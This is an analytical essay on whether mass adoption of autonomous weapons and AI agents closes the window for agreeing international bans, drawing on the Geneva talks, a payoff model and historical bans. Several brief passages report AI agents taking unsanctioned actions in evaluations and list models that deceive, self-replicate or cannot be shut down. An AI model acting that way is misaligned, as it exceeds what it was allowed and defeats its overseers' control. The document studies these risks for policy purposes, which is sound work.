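# Whether mass adoption of autonomous weapons and AI agents closes the time for agreeing bans

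## The claim that a ban must come before use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has urged governments to ban such weapons by treaty, and it has argued from the start that the treaty must come before armies field them. In 2025 another group of campaigners asked governments to agree, while they still can, on a list of forbidden uses and behaviours for artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Both appeals presuppose a prohibition window, a period in which the states or firms whose conduct a ban would change can still agree to it. A pre-emptive ban is one they agree to before anyone has put the weapon or system into use.

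Armed drones with growing autonomy have since come into large-scale use in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva again failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report from the conference, Løvold (2026) writes that they settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The drones may seem to explain the failure in Geneva, and the rapid adoption of AI by firms and armed forces may seem likely to defeat the wider appeal in the same way.

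### Three grades of autonomy

A small drone with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge can operate with different degrees of autonomy. If it is remotely piloted, a person watches the video, finds a target and steers the drone until it hits. An enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio link. With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the target and marks it on the screen, but software then steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack, even if the link drops. With autonomous target selection, the operator sets an area and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles within a few square kilometres, and launches the drone. Its software searches the area, matches what the camera sees against the type, and attacks a target that no person has individually chosen.

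For the purposes of a treaty, a drone is an autonomous weapon only if it selects its own target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, calls selection the "definitional core" in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Selection separates autonomous weapons from software that advises a human and from weapons that strike a target a human has already chosen. For Sari, the dividing line is whether the machine identifies the particular object as a target. People can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. Sari's clearest example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition whose users do not need to know beforehand where any radar is. It circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems, and dives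 on a match.

Diplomats have drafted a similar definition. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still meets the definition if a person has set the parameters of the target. The group had difficulty settling the wording, dropping the word "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it that December.

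Human control is the degree to which people understand and direct a system's use of force and can stop it, and states disagree about how much of it to require. The standard in the December 2025 draft is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders could meet it by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by keeping a way to switch the weapon off. In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, while Russia wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of control.

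### The CCW and the campaign of 2013

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A ban on autonomous weapons would be another protocol.

States parties to the CCW decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN disarmament office, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus means no state formally objects, so a state can let a text pass while disliking parts of it. The rule has helped bring militarily powerful states into the talks, but it has also slowed progress, because one determined government can block a decision that nearly all the others want. Ebo and Prizeman add that in another disarmament body with the same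 rule, governments can "hide behind" the one that objects. A failed meeting is therefore a poor guide to how many states opposed a ban.

Governments that lose patience with the rule can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the main users of autonomous weapons stay out, the prohibition window has closed for them even though other states have agreed a ban.

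The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition first coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched in London on 23 April 2013. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaigners thought they had some time, and a press notice for the launch, Article 36's *Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Launch in London, 23 April 2013* (2013), put possible deployment within the next 20 years. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told Inter Press Service, in *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013), that the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was a model because states had agreed to it before anyone fielded the lasers.

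There were two arguments for acting quickly. The first was that if some countries deployed the weapons, others might feel compelled to give up their own restraint. The second was that countries could become committed to the weapons. The launch statement called for agreement before investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine "make it difficult to change course". In its own release that day, Human Rights Watch (2013) used almost the same sentence but ended it with "impossible to stop". The difference matters because a campaign can overcome difficulty with effort or a more modest treaty, but any later attempt would be pointless if stopping the weapons were impossible.

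Within six months of the campaign's launch, states agreed to begin talks at the CCW, though the mandate was only for an informal meeting of experts (Human Rights Watch, 2017). Some supporters of a treaty want less than the campaign asked for in 2013. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written ahead of the November 2026 conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls on states to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft are narrower still. They mainly cover weapons that no army could use in compliance with the existing laws of war, so a state that accepted them would give up little it may lawfully do today. Any judgement about whether a ban has become harder to agree therefore needs to specify which of these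 bans it means.

### AI agents and AI red lines

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, using tools and accounts, with little human direction between steps. A firm might ask one to fix a bug in its software; the agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and submits the result. This freedom to act also lets an agent do things nobody asked for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs.

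An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid whatever its benefits. The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not commit signatories to any particular red line, but the campaign's website, updated since the launch, gives ten examples.

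| Kind | Domain | What the example would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Giving AI systems launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Use | Mass surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human |
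| Use | Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Use | Persuasion | Systems that out-persuade human experts, in campaigns to manipulate large populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help to develop them |
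| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them |

Autonomous weapons are on the list, so the weapons talks are partly a trial of one red line as well as an analogy for the others. The distinction between uses and behaviours matters in practice because, when a ban covers only a use, the capability may still spread through lawful products. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

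The call asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the next steps on its website aim only to begin the process by then, through a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers that launches them. The reasons for choosing 2026 also differ from those of the 2013 campaign. The organisers warn that delay could leave less room for intervention, "both technically and politically", but the evidence they cite is about capability: models that deceive, models that could help to make biological weapons, and forecasts that AI systems will soon be able to replicate on their own. They say little about firms coming to rely on AI. The claim examined here is that time runs out because users will not give the technology up, which is a different concern from the technology becoming uncontrollable.

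### The claim in four steps

1. A ban costs least before use. No army or firm has yet bought the system, trained with it or planned around it, so those who agree to a ban give up only a prospect.
2. Use creates dependence and blurs the line. Dependence is the cost a user would bear by giving up a system already built into its work or its forces. The line blurs because practice produces intermediate cases, such as drones with terminal guidance, which may need only new software to select their own targets.
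3. This happened to autonomous weapons during the Russia–Ukraine war.
4. It is now happening to AI red lines, as firms hand work to agents and armed forces adopt AI.

The claim that a ban must come before use is less certain than it sounds, because before use there are no victims and a government can reply that nobody has shown the harm. Russia took this position at the September 2026 meeting, where its delegate saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions and pointed to the weapons' advantages. States banned landmines and cluster munitions after long use had made the damage plain. Use can therefore strengthen the case for a ban while also increasing what states would give up by accepting one, and the claim holds only if the second effect grows faster.

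Advocates of a ban have given different moments at which it becomes too late to agree one. Human Rights Watch (2018) put it at roughly first use, warning that once the weapons appear in arsenals "it will be too late". Read strictly, that moment passed before the campaign for a ban began in 2013, since Israel was exporting the Harpy well before then. The ICRC accepts that autonomous weapons are already in use and still calls for a treaty, but warns that after wide deployment the risks will be "far harder to contain". The campaign's 2013 launch statement, which mentions investment and doctrine, comes closest to setting the moment at dependence, when armies have come to rely on the weapons. Dependence can come before wide use, as when an army reorganises itself around a weapon it has never fired. An army can also fire thousands of a weapon without depending on it, if it could replace that weapon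 within a month. If first use is decisive, bans on weapons already in service should be very rare, whereas if dependence is decisive, the heaviest users should resist a ban while other states remain willing to agree one.

Different evidence bears on each step. Theory can show under what conditions use would make agreement harder, though not whether those conditions held in Geneva. Earlier bans provide real-world evidence on the first two steps, but there are few of them, and states may have banned early only what they never much wanted. Survey experiments can isolate one link, whether a rival's use changes support for a ban, but most respondents are not treaty negotiators.

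The step about the Russia–Ukraine war needs two kinds of evidence. Battlefield observation can show what level of autonomy the armies used and how widely. The diplomatic record can show whether governments later changed their positions and whether they cited the war as a reason. Even if the timing matched closely, other explanations would remain possible. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the stalemate at the CCW on its members' lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule and the absence of deadlines, all of which predated the drones. The war also worsened relations between the governments whose consent the CCW requires. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that geopolitical tension was straining the talks and that the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

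Adoption data can show how many firms use AI agents and for what, but ordinary office use crosses none of the ten AI red lines in the table. Case reports are more relevant because they show what happens to a limit on military AI once a customer relies on the system, although publicly known cases are unlikely to be typical. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, from The Future Society, summarises a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants observed that developers already use AI to improve AI, which makes any chosen limit "politically and technically contentious", and that governments may hesitate to restrict AI in power grids or finance because slow adoption would mean losing benefits. These remarks describe blurred limits and a reluctance to give up benefits, much as the second step predicts. However, they are the expectations of people who work on red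 lines, and the summary includes no case of a government refusing a red line on those grounds.

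## Theory of how use changes the chance of a ban

The worry behind the 2013 campaign dates back at least to 1980, when David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what later writers call the dilemma of control. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the second half of the dilemma, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia's objection to preventive restrictions matches the first half, and the campaigners' warning about investment and doctrine matches the second.

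Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology in time, which is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, covers some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and describes how advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two. As cars or factories multiply, the damage becomes harder to deny, engineers show that cleaner methods are affordable, and regulation catches up. This is only partly encouraging for a weapons treaty, because nobody can compel a state to join one the way a government can compel carmakers to fit cleaner engines. The article also considers why nuclear power, for Collingridge the clearest case of the dilemma, turned out to be fairly safe. Much of the risk is concentrated in a small number of plants run by technically competent organisations. Small drones lack that advantage because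 anyone can buy one in a shop and arm it.

Collingridge's remedies, as listed by Genus and Stirling, include keeping technical options open and managing entrenchment. On this view, a system of many small units leaves more choices open than a few large plants tied to specialised and expensive infrastructure. By that test, a cheap drone ought to be easy to abandon, but it would be harder for an army that has reorganised its infantry around drones, because it would have to find another way to do what they do.

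### An illustrative payoff model

A small calculation helps separate the different effects of use. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how the quantities interact.

Two rival states are considering a ban on a weapon. Each gains *b* from its own use of the weapon and loses *c* from its rival's use. A state loses *k* if it gives up systems it has already fielded, so *k* measures its dependence on them. Under a ban, each state expects the other to cheat undetected with probability *v*.

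Without a ban both states use the weapon, and each ends up with *b − c*. Under a ban, a state that complies pays *k* and still expects to lose *vc* to cheating, so it ends up with *−k − vc*. It prefers the ban when the second sum is larger than the first, which rearranges to

*c*(1 − *v*) > *b* + *k*.

The left side is the harm the ban would spare the state, and the right side is what the state gives up.

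| Situation | *c* | *b* | *v* | *k* | Harm avoided | Cost of the ban | Prefers a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| After fielding | 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | No |
| Harm becomes plain | 14 | 6 | 0.2 | 3 | 11.2 | 9 | Yes |
| Cheating becomes easier | 14 | 6 | 0.4 | 3 | 8.4 | 9 | No |

In this example the prohibition window closes, reopens and closes again, and only the first closure comes from dependence. Better inspection could have prevented that closure. With *k* at 3 and *c* still at 10, the state gains from a ban again if *v*, the chance of undetected cheating, falls below 0.1. But if *v* had been 0.4 at the outset, both sides of the comparison would have equalled 6 and the state would have seen no gain in a ban even before anyone fielded the weapon, so a pre-emptive ban can fail for reasons unrelated to use.

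The effect of *k* also depends on how far ahead a government looks. Suppose *b* and *c* recur every year, while the state incurs *k* only once. In the second row, the ban then leaves the state 2 better off each year, which offsets the 3 in eighteen months. A government at peace could wait that long, but one fighting for survival might not, so even a moderate *k* could be decisive for it.

### Proven value and dependence

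Combat gives buyers evidence that a weapon works. "If your drone hasn't been tested in Ukraine, it's still just a toy", the Ukrainian parliamentarian Oleksandra Ustinova says in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a commentary by a reporter who has spent time with drone units. Jamming also raises the value of software that can finish an attack without a radio link.

Proof that a weapon works can make a ban more attractive, because a weapon that works for one side usually works for the other. If experience in battle doubles both *b* and *c* in the second row, to 12 and 20, the harm avoided rises to 16 and the loss from the ban to 15, so a state that had rejected the ban accepts it. Proof of value ends a state's willingness to accept a ban when the state expects to gain more than its rival, perhaps because it has better software or fewer soldiers. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher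 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, tells AI Frontiers that Ukraine is moving towards crewless systems because it needs "to conserve a limited human force". For a state in that position, *k* is also likely to be high, because the state would have to find people to replace the machines.

Dependence on a technology can build up without anyone deciding on it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites a 1982 CIA assessment that the Soviet armed forces had become "increasingly dependent" on new space systems for intelligence, navigation and targeting. Satellites had begun as niche equipment for surveillance and science. By the time the superpowers were negotiating over anti-satellite weapons, both had many satellites that a treaty might affect.

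Dependence on a weapon also gives some people a stake in keeping it. Collingridge's critics and followers agree that by the time a technology's harms are clear, groups with an interest in its continuing have formed. The UCLA article adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread thinly, so the beneficiaries have more reason to organise. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, argues that it is time to go all in on AI weapons because Pandora's box is already open. As a manufacturer, he has an interest in that conclusion, so his remark is better evidence of lobbying than of whether a ban is still possible.

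### Practice that becomes the norm

The payoff model assumes that governments know what they want and that use changes only what they stand to lose. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that use can change what governments and publics think is acceptable. They distinguish fundamental norms, which are public standards of right and wrong such as human rights, from procedural norms, which are an organisation's standards of what works. Most scholars had studied how states debate fundamental norms. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can form in testing, training and combat, with little public debate, and then alter fundamental norms.

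An army might adopt a system to protect its own troops. As the system becomes the ordinary way of doing a job, its usefulness comes to justify its use. Bode and Huelss's main example is American drone strikes. The strikes remained legally contested, yet 75 per cent of American voters in a 2013 poll approved of them against people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. In a later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, they argue that air defence systems with autonomous features, in service for decades, have already shaped what counts as meaningful human control. A negotiator who now asks for a stricter standard has to explain why it should not apply to those systems too.

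This account is plausible but largely untested. The 2018 article sets out a research programme, and a single poll taken after years of strikes cannot show that the strikes changed anyone's mind. Bode and Huelss (2017) also point to the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined agreed rules on the conduct of war. But they acknowledge that states stigmatised and comprehensively regulated chemical and nuclear weapons only after using them, so use can lead to a norm against a weapon too. Soldiers quoted by AI Frontiers disagree about limits. Illia, of Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade, wants to answer Russian violations in kind. Vasyl, who commands a drone unit, would limit battlefield AI to guiding munitions to preprogrammed coordinates, and a third soldier, Danilo, insists that a human take part in every process. A handful of interviews cannot establish which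 attitude is more common, but some people who fight alongside these weapons still want limits on them.

Practice also makes it harder to define which weapons a ban would cover. Bode and Huelss observe that many weapons platforms are arguably "only a software update away" from greater autonomy, and that one weapon may have several modes. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, could in theory detect, select and fire on a person unaided, though Bode and Huelss found it unclear how easily its operators could switch it to such a mode. American policy separates autonomous from "semi-autonomous" weapons by whether they select their own targets, which the political scientist Heather Roff calls "a distinction without difference".

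If terminal guidance and autonomous target selection differ only in software, a ban is easy both to comply with and to evade. An army can comply by removing the update and keeping its drones, but it can also reinstall the update overnight, and the drones will look the same. With *k* at 0.5, *v* at 0.4, and *b* and *c* at their original 6 and 10, the ban falls short, with 6 for it and 6.5 against. Negotiators could instead ban something visible, such as all armed drones of a certain size. That would make cheating easier to detect, but states would have to give up far more.

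### Cheating and the problem of inspection

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has said that governments considering limits on military AI face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. The description fits only if *b* + *k* is smaller than *c*. A state that gains more from its own use than it loses from its rival's would refuse a ban even with perfect inspection, and it would have a strong incentive to give the risk of cheating as its reason.

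Where the description does fit, the chance of an agreement depends on whether states can check each other. Vaynman and Volpe trace this to two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much inspection a treaty needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would see. Battleships looked nothing like merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear technology is separate from the rest of a country's forces, so states could let inspectors in without exposing much else. When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are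 hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", a treaty needs intrusive inspections that no state will accept.

They classified 24 weapons technologies and counted 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category over time. Two of these changes bear on whether using a weapon ends the chance to agree a ban. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets had moved their missiles into hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed limits. Agreement became possible after the missiles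 entered service, partly because of how the Soviets had deployed them.

Bans on space weapons became harder to agree as space technology developed. In 1967 the superpowers could agree not to station nuclear weapons in orbit because each trusted its own intelligence services to spot a violation. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite systems. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

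In this classification, drones entered the dead zone in 2006, seven years before the campaign for a ban and sixteen before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Commercial competition made small drones cheap and spread them across many civilian industries, so a factory for armed drones looked like any other drone factory. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the chance of a verifiable ban on armed drones had largely disappeared before the campaign or the invasion, and civilian adoption did more than fighting to remove it. They expect a verifiable ban on military AI to be even harder, because the evidence of its purpose is in code that states will not show each other.

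The evidence for the dead zone is thinner than its five cases suggest. Negotiators considered limits for cyber weapons, drones and space but failed to agree. For motor vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement and no serious proposal, so the case is weak evidence about whether an agreement was possible. States did agree a treaty on biological weapons, though without a system of verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats that treaty as a warning, because decades of negotiation have not added inspections, and predicts that software will present even greater obstacles. But the treaty also shows that states will sometimes ban what they cannot check. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies like AI, states restrict how others use a system but not whether they possess it. Violations would then be easier to see, but only after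 they had caused damage.

Cheating can also become easier just because time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of advanced AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both comply, but their stocks of computing power keep growing, so the later a country started to cheat, the faster it would catch up. In the worked example, the follower would need 12 months to draw level at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years in. After 18.9 months, the figure drops below 6.89 months, and deterring a secret advance then takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. But in the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile even though nobody has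 fielded what it forbids. If a real agreement became harder during a period of rapid adoption, an observer could easily mistake the effect of growing computing power for an effect of adoption.

### How use can reopen the window

Use also produces evidence against a weapon. The soldier who told AI Frontiers that automated guidance was "awesome" had also seen it lock onto targets whether or not they were civilian vehicles. The third row of the table shows the effect of visible victims, with *c* rising from 10 to 14 and the ban winning despite dependence. However, *c* measures what a government stands to lose from its rival's use, so deaths in a distant country change the calculation only if the government cares about them or its voters make it care. Campaigners spend much of their effort trying to make one or the other happen.

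Stigma affects *b* instead, because a state that uses a shameful weapon loses allies and reputation. If this lowers *b* from 6 to 4 in the second row and dependence stays the same, the ban wins by 8 to 7. Landmines and poison gas, for example, became stigmatised after they were used. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives four conditions that favour arms control: there is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, the weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value, compliance can be checked, and only a few states need to agree. Prior use is not one of these conditions, so on this view it matters only through its effect on them. It may well make a weapon seem more horrible while also blurring the line between what is permitted and what is prohibited.

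Disappointing performance does little to help a ban if the weapon fails for everyone, because *b* and *c* fall together. If both are halved in the second row, the ban loses by 4 to 6, because there is little harm left to avoid and the state would still have to pay to reorganise. A ban has better prospects when a weapon disappoints the army using it but continues to hurt other people.

The last mechanism is a state's fear of its own weapon. In the basic model a state worries only about its rival's use, but some systems could also harm the state that builds them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically valuable work. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If they think the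 harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race. If they think it would be large enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, under some conditions both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake.

The payoff model can include the same idea by subtracting from *b* the damage a state expects from its own system. In the second row, any expected loss over 1 is enough to restore the ban. This route depends less on inspection than the others, since a state that fears its own weapon has a reason to hold back even if its rival might cheat. It is weaker for drones, because an army that may lose a few vehicles to a malfunction has much less to fear than a state that may lose control of a superintelligent system. Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of superintelligence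 is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls, but accept that the room for a moratorium still looks limited. Polls of the public are weak evidence here, because in their model the decision depends on what governments fear.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only two states, but the weapons talks involve many more. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the government with the most to lose can decide the outcome even if the inequality holds comfortably for all the others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews another way that larger numbers can make restraint less attractive. When the gain from breaking a rule is fixed and the harm is spread over everyone, each additional participant reduces a rule-breaker's share of the harm.

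The model also has states choose only once, whereas they deal with one another repeatedly. Each can therefore comply as long as the others do and resume using the weapon if the others stop complying. Dasdan explains that such an arrangement can hold if the participants value the future enough and can detect violations. The model understates the prospects for a ban among governments that meet these conditions. It also assumes that a state accepting the ban intends to obey it, although a state planning to cheat would welcome a treaty that nobody can check.

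Domestic politics is also missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists reasons other than verification that negotiations fail, including partisan obstruction, a lack of political will among senior leaders, and lobbying against regulation. Any of these can prevent a treaty that would benefit the country as a whole. It also mentions issue linkage, where governments make agreement on one subject depend on concessions in another, so a state may block a weapons treaty because of a dispute over something else.

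Finally, the inequality includes only a state's own gains and losses. A government that thinks it wrong to let software choose whom to kill may accept a ban that leaves it militarily worse off, and seeing the weapon used could strengthen that belief.

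## Past bans agreed before and after a weapon was used

More than a century before the campaign against autonomous weapons, governments first tried to ban modern weapons that had not yet been used. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts to control a weapon, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The paper counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even without a formal treaty. If a weapon's first use decided whether a ban could work, bans agreed before first use should have fared much better than those agreed afterward, and the later bans should be very rare.

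### Balloons and gas at The Hague

In December 1898 the Russian government proposed that a peace conference at The Hague prohibit dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had made little use of balloons, and the first aeroplane flight was five years away. The conference accepted the ban in July 1899, but only for five years. By the time it lapsed in 1905, progress in flight had made the great powers wary, according to a legal commentary reprinted in *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, on the Swedish law database lagen.nu. When a second conference renewed the ban in 1907, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, and Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified.

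The opportunity to ban bombing from aircraft had shrunk before any army dropped a bomb from an aeroplane. No armed force depended on air power in 1907, so *k* in the payoff model was close to zero, but *b*, the benefit governments expected from aircraft, had risen.

A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth count 78 German air raids on Britain during the war, which killed about 1,400 people. A separate 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns also failed to prevent such attacks. In 1939 Germany accepted an American appeal to spare cities but bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences.

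The 1899 conference also dealt with poison gas, when it was still little more than a prospect. The parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed that, in wars among themselves, they would not use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases (ICRC). The United States did not ratify the declaration (National Defense University Press, 2020). The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, had argued that future weapons might prove decisive, according to The Trench, a website about chemical weapons.

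The ban failed within a year of the war starting. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, without effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions in January 1915, and neither attack achieved anything. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany answered protests by pointing out that the declaration covered only projectiles. The canisters were not projectiles, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

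Scharre and Lamberth attribute the breach of the gas ban largely to ignorance. In 1915 nobody knew how little gas would achieve, both sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. A state that renounces an untried weapon gives up little when it signs, but it doesn't know how useful the weapon would be and may be tempted to find out during a war. The drafters also had to guess how armies would deliver gas, and they assumed it would be in shells.

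### The seabed and the weather

Two early bans from the 1970s have lasted. In the Seabed Treaty of 1971, states agreed not to place weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Many states joined, but the two superpowers did most of the negotiating. The Soviet Union wanted to remove all military equipment from the seabed. The United States refused because it considered its seabed sensors for detecting submarines essential to its defence. The superpowers therefore banned only weapons of mass destruction, which neither had placed on the seabed, and allowed the sensors to stay. They needed no inspectors, since the Americans reasoned that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large to hide.

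The Environmental Modification Convention followed in 1977. The United States had renounced environmental warfare on its own in 1972, worried that future technology might let armies manipulate the environment. The parties gave up techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", so smaller interventions remain lawful. The ban was only partly pre-emptive, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Indochina during the Vietnam War to prolong the rains. Armed forces have not developed environmental weapons since, so Scharre and Lamberth judge the ban a success. They also believe the weapons would have had military value, though this is hard to test when none exist.

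### Blinding lasers

The campaigners modelled their effort from the beginning on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which took nine years to achieve. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a beam that can destroy a tank's optical sensors can also blind its crew. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) estimates that roughly thirty countries had a military interest in lasers.

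In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested governments objected and most of the rest thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which later led the effort for a ban. Swedish proposals at the UN in 1988 also failed, and an American legal memorandum reproduced by the ICRC treated that failure as a sign that a ban lacked international support.

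Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC convened four meetings of experts, who examined the technology, the injuries and the law. Most of the experts at the last meeting favoured a new CCW protocol. In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW and strengthen its rules on landmines. Governments left room for a protocol on another weapon only because Sweden kept pressing them to. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser ban and only the United States opposed one.

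Over the next few months the weapon came close to being sold. Norinco, a Chinese company, marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" and listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. American manufacturers were preparing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect. In July, 51 members of the American Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in favour of a ban. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle laser, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The next day Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations. States adopted the protocol on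 13 October.

A small group of the most concerned states had settled the main wording among themselves, and many others said they would have liked something stricter. The protocol bans parties from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so someone whose range-finder blinds a person by accident has not broken the rule. Armies also kept dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and could achieve much the same effect in battle. Governments with advanced armies had a further reason to agree. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts expected rich countries to lose their lead within 20 or 30 years at most.

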